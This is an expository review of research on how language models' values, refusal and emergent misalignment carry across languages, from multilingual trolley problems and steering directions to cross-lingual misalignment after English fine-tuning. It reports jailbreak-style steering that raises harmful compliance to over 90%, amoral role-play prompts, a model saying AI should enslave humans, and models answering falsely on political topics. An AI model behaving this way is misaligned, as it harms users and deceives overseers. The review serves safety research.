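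Honesty is a better test of transfer, because most facts are the same in every language. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) tested 12 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. The models answered the questions in English and in professional translations into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. Their English answers were more detailed and coherent, but the gap in truthfulness was smaller than the researchers had expected. This result is encouraging for Basque, which is unrelated to the other four languages. However, a less detailed answer makes fewer claims that could be false, so the models may be less truthful in their weaker languages than the small gap suggests.

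### Trolley problems in 107 languages

The broadest behavioural study, *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), built on the Moral Machine. That online experiment collected about 40 million human judgements of which of two groups a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. Jin and colleagues wrote 460 such dilemmas in English and used Google Translate to put them into 107 languages. They presented each dilemma in each language with its two options in both orders, for a total of 98,440 prompts.

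The dilemmas varied the potential victims' species (human or pet), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. For each factor, the researchers calculated how often a model saved one kind of victim over another, such as the young over the old. They supplied the beginning of an answer so that models would choose rather than decline. They compared the choices of 19 models with those of people in the countries where each language is spoken.

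Few of the models matched human preferences well overall. The match varied between languages, but it wasn't consistently worse in languages with less training text. Refusal, by contrast, usually fails most often in those languages.

This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because a model that guesses can appear to match people's choices well. Suppose people save the younger victim in 70% of dilemmas. A model that always does so in English differs from them by 30 percentage points. If the same model understands no Yoruba and always picks the first option, it will save the younger victim half the time, because each dilemma appears in both orders. It would then differ from people by only 20 points, and so score better in Yoruba than in English, even though its Yoruba answers don't reflect any values.

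A perfect match with human answers is not necessarily desirable either. Jin and colleagues point out that those answers show what people chose, not what a machine should do. Few people would want a car to spare executives over homeless people, even if most respondents chose that.

### Directions for seven values

In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) computed directions for commonsense morality, duty-based ethics, utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness in 16 languages. Their method was much like the one others used to compute refusal directions, but it used pairs of texts that differ in one value, such as a true and a false answer. They studied models from three families: Llama-2, trained mostly on English; Qwen, trained mainly on Chinese and English; and BLOOMZ, trained on a more even mix of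 languages.

A direction's accuracy is how often it correctly ranked the two texts in a new pair, where guessing gives 50%. The lowest accuracy for any language in a model's training data was 65%, for Chichewa in the smallest BLOOMZ model. Chichewa, a language of southern Africa, made up only 0.00007% of that model's training text. The largest BLOOMZ model scored above 81% in 10 of its 12 languages. Accuracy and similarity between languages were highest in the middle layers, as with other kinds of meaning.

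In the Llama and Qwen models, directions from high-resource languages often classified texts in low-resource languages at least as well as those languages' own directions did. The reverse was less common. In BLOOMZ, which is more balanced across languages, directions transferred both ways, except in the lowest-resource languages. One explanation is that English examples give a cleaner estimate of a shared direction, as they may for refusal.

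Related languages had more similar value directions, but only when the comparison accounted for differences in training text. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the correlation between two languages' family relationship and the similarity of their value directions was −0.04 across all pairs, but averaged 0.77 among pairs with similar resources.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether the English harmfulness direction could control behaviour in 11 other languages. Steering with it raised the smallest Llama-2 model's compliance with harmful requests from an average of 6.4% to 93.9%, close to the 97.4% reached with each language's own direction. Yet in the same model, English value directions were less similar to those of other languages than those languages' directions were to one another. A direction can evidently work well in other languages without being nearly parallel to their own directions.

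This was the only value they steered, so their evidence that values can be controlled across languages is further evidence about refusal. For fairness and duty, they showed that the models contain the information, but not that the models act on it. They also machine-translated English datasets and kept the English labels. A direction that ranks the Tamil pairs correctly therefore shows that the model can apply those labels to Tamil text, but it is little evidence of what Tamil speakers consider fair.

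### The assistant's character in 31 languages

A chat model's values may depend partly on the character it plays. Companies train models to act as a helpful assistant, but users can ask them to play a pirate or a soldier. The assistant axis is a model's average internal activity when it answers as itself minus the average when it plays other characters. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) computed this axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B, using 30 roles and 50 questions.

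The cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 in Spanish to 0.378 in Swahili. It averaged 0.846 in high-resource languages, 0.777 in medium-resource ones and 0.577 in low-resource ones. Measurement noise explains little of the divergence from English. Axes from two separate runs had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. With that much noise, the English and Swahili axes would still show a similarity of about √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93, if their underlying directions were identical.

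The axis was also shorter in low-resource languages, which means that the assistant and the other characters were less distinct. This may reflect the model's skill in the language more than its values. Qwen3-32B fully played the assigned role in 82.4% of its replies in high-resource languages but only 37.9% in low-resource ones. Yoo and colleagues used only fully played replies, and the trends held when they included the rest. But a model that writes Swahili poorly may still make a soldier and a doctor sound much like its assistant.

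Chinese was an exception. Although it has plenty of training text, its axis had a similarity of only 0.621 to the English axis and averaged 0.509 with those of the remaining languages, which averaged 0.785 among themselves. The Chinese axis was also the longest. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the assistant may be more of a rule-follower in Chinese, because Qwen models decline or answer falsely on some politically sensitive subjects in that language. Alternatively, a model may develop a more distinctive representation in the language it knows best. English was similarly distinct in the Llama-2 model that Xu and colleagues studied.

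These differences had only a small effect on behaviour. Yoo and colleagues gave the model harmful requests in nine languages, inside a role-play with an amoral character, and it gave clear, useful help with 51.1% of them. Steering towards the assistant lowered this to as little as 22.9%, and steering away raised it to as much as 57.7%. When steering away, the language's own axis raised harmful help by an average of 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did. When steering towards the assistant, the difference between the two axes was statistically significant at only one steering strength.

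According to the abstract, the model "does not carry a single assistant representation across languages". The paper's later description of a partly shared representation fits the steering results better. If the assistant representation in Swahili or Thai were entirely separate, the English axis should have worked much less well in those languages.

The differences could still matter for a proposed safety method, which raises a model's activity along the axis whenever it falls below a threshold set in English. English was the only language in which the model's normal activity was above the threshold. In the other 30, the method would interfere with ordinary conversations, most strongly in the languages with the least text.

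*Personality Vector* (2025) learned changes to a model's personality from English dialogues and merged them into a Korean and a Chinese model, whose personalities shifted in the intended direction. Yoo and colleagues cite a finding by Kim and Kang that directions for an "evil" character transfer better from high-resource to low-resource languages than the other way round. This matches Xu and colleagues' results for values.

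### Misalignment learned in English

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code when users asked for programming help. Afterwards, it sometimes answered innocent questions with violent advice and said that AI should enslave humans.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after such training. They found several features for misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the misalignment most strongly. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

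If such features serve every language, a model that learns to misbehave in English should also misbehave in Hindi. Da Matta, Adesina and colleagues tested this in *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, presented at ICML in 2026. They used 3.35-billion-parameter models from Tiny Aya, Cohere's family of small open models, which covers more than 70 languages. They fine-tuned the models on harmful English data, then tested them in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba.

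The misalignment spread to all the languages, but unevenly. The researchers also found what appears to be a shared direction for misalignment inside the network. Misalignment was stronger in languages whose internal representations overlapped more with that direction. Their abstract gives no rates for individual languages, so the size of the differences is unclear.

The training was all in English, so completely separate systems for each language can't easily explain this spread. The uneven strength fits a shared core that some languages activate more easily than others. Cohere reports that another team found that most of Tiny Aya's sparse autoencoder features are shared across languages, with a much smaller set specific to particular languages or scripts. It would therefore be surprising if misalignment stayed in one language.

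*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that models can learn to misbehave only in the training domain, but that misbehaving across domains is a more stable and efficient solution. Misbehaving only in English is presumably a narrower solution than misbehaving in every language, so training may favour the broader one for the same reason.

But where the misalignment spreads may depend on how similar a prompt is to the training data, rather than on a common direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that a model misbehaved most on prompts that the original model represented as similar to that data. Distance from the data had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with how "evil" the answers were. The paper found no general misalignment direction that worked across separately trained models, though a single model could still have one that its languages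 share. If similarity is what matters, Portuguese might be affected more than Yoruba because Tiny Aya represents Portuguese prompts more like English ones.

Both explanations predict the same pattern after English training, but training on harmful Hindi data would help distinguish them. If similarity to the training data matters more, Urdu and Marathi, which are closely related to Hindi, should be affected more than English. If a common direction matters more, the languages should keep roughly the same order as after English training. Removing the direction and checking whether misbehaviour falls in all eight languages would test more directly whether the direction causes the misbehaviour.

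Misalignment can spread unevenly even within English. *Do LLMs condition safety behaviour on dialect*, a preliminary forum post, tested a version of Qwen2.5-14B that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice in standard American English. It behaved better when the requests were in African American English, although the original model had treated the two dialects alike. The author also trained a model to misbehave in only one dialect by including examples of good behaviour in the other. Models can therefore tie misbehaviour to one variety of a language when the training data contain such a contrast, even if they tend to generalise across varieties otherwise.

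As in tests of refusal, weak language skills can make a corrupted model look safer than it is. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* tested Tiny Aya on harmful prompts that mixed English with another language. Before any harmful training, about 30% of the replies were confused: the model answered in the wrong language, translated the prompt or wrote nonsense. A test that sorted replies only into safe and unsafe would have rated the model 96% safe, though the model refused only 66% of the prompts. After fine-tuning in English, about 45% of replies were confused. If similar confusion occurs in Hausa or Yoruba, a low rate of misaligned answers may mean only that the model couldn't express its misalignment.

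A judge may also make the opposite error and mistake a strange reply for a malicious one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore counts only real changes in behaviour as emergent misalignment and excludes changes caused by lost ability. This distinction matters most in languages that a model handled badly before the training.

Even if languages share a misalignment direction, different components might produce the misalignment in each language. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, each trained on a different harmful dataset, and ranked their attention heads by how much they contributed to a misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in every version. The model has hundreds of heads, so this can't be chance, but some heads may contribute heavily to almost any direction. Making the same comparison between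 Hindi and English answers from one corrupted model would show more about whether misalignment depends on the same heads in both languages.

### Moral judgements in a foreign language

People also give different moral answers in different languages. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a bystander into its path. Costa and colleagues reported in 2014 that people are more willing to sacrifice the one person when they read such a dilemma in a foreign language.

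The effect now looks small. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a meta-analysis that found it only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim, such as pushing someone off a footbridge. Even there, the average effect was below 0.2 standard deviations, the usual threshold for a small effect. If 30% of people would push the bystander when asked in their native language, a shift of a full 0.2 standard deviations would raise that to about 37%.

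Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that using a foreign language dulled people's emotions in both dilemmas but changed their judgements only in the footbridge case, and the weaker emotions did not account for the change. This is evidence against the popular explanation that a foreign language changes judgements by weakening the emotional reaction to killing. In further scenarios, language affected judgements when the action broke a social or moral norm. Geipel and colleagues propose that people have less access to their knowledge of norms in a foreign language, perhaps because they learned those norms in their native one.

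The review raises two other possibilities. The effect may be small and unreliable, or a foreign language may influence judgement in several ways that could partly cancel out. For instance, someone might care less about breaking a rule, which would make them more willing to push the bystander, but also care less about how many people die, which would make them less willing.

*Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* (2024) reports that people using a regional language shift away from rule-based moral judgements, similar to the shift seen with foreign languages. If the participants grew up speaking the regional language, poor comprehension can't be the whole explanation. Outside morality, *Thinking in a Non-native Language* (2020) describes research in which people using a foreign language were less influenced by how a problem was worded and less superstitious about events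 such as breaking a mirror.

People's answers probably differ because each language brings different norms to mind, not because a bilingual person has two sets of values. Different answers in Arabic and English are therefore weak evidence that a language model has separate values for each, especially if it understands one of them less well. However, Gemini's 41-point gap between Portuguese and French is many times larger than the average effect of a foreign language on people's answers.

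The human studies can't show how a model's components are arranged. They record which option people chose and sometimes how they felt, without disrupting any part of the brain, so they don't even show whether a bilingual person's moral judgements depend on the same brain tissue in both languages. The proposed causes may also have no counterpart in a model. A person may feel a rule more strongly in the language in which a parent taught it, but a model learns all its languages from text, usually during the same training. If a model also became more willing to push the bystander when asked in Swahili, the cause could be a mistranslated dilemma, a weaker signal along a shared direction, or something else.
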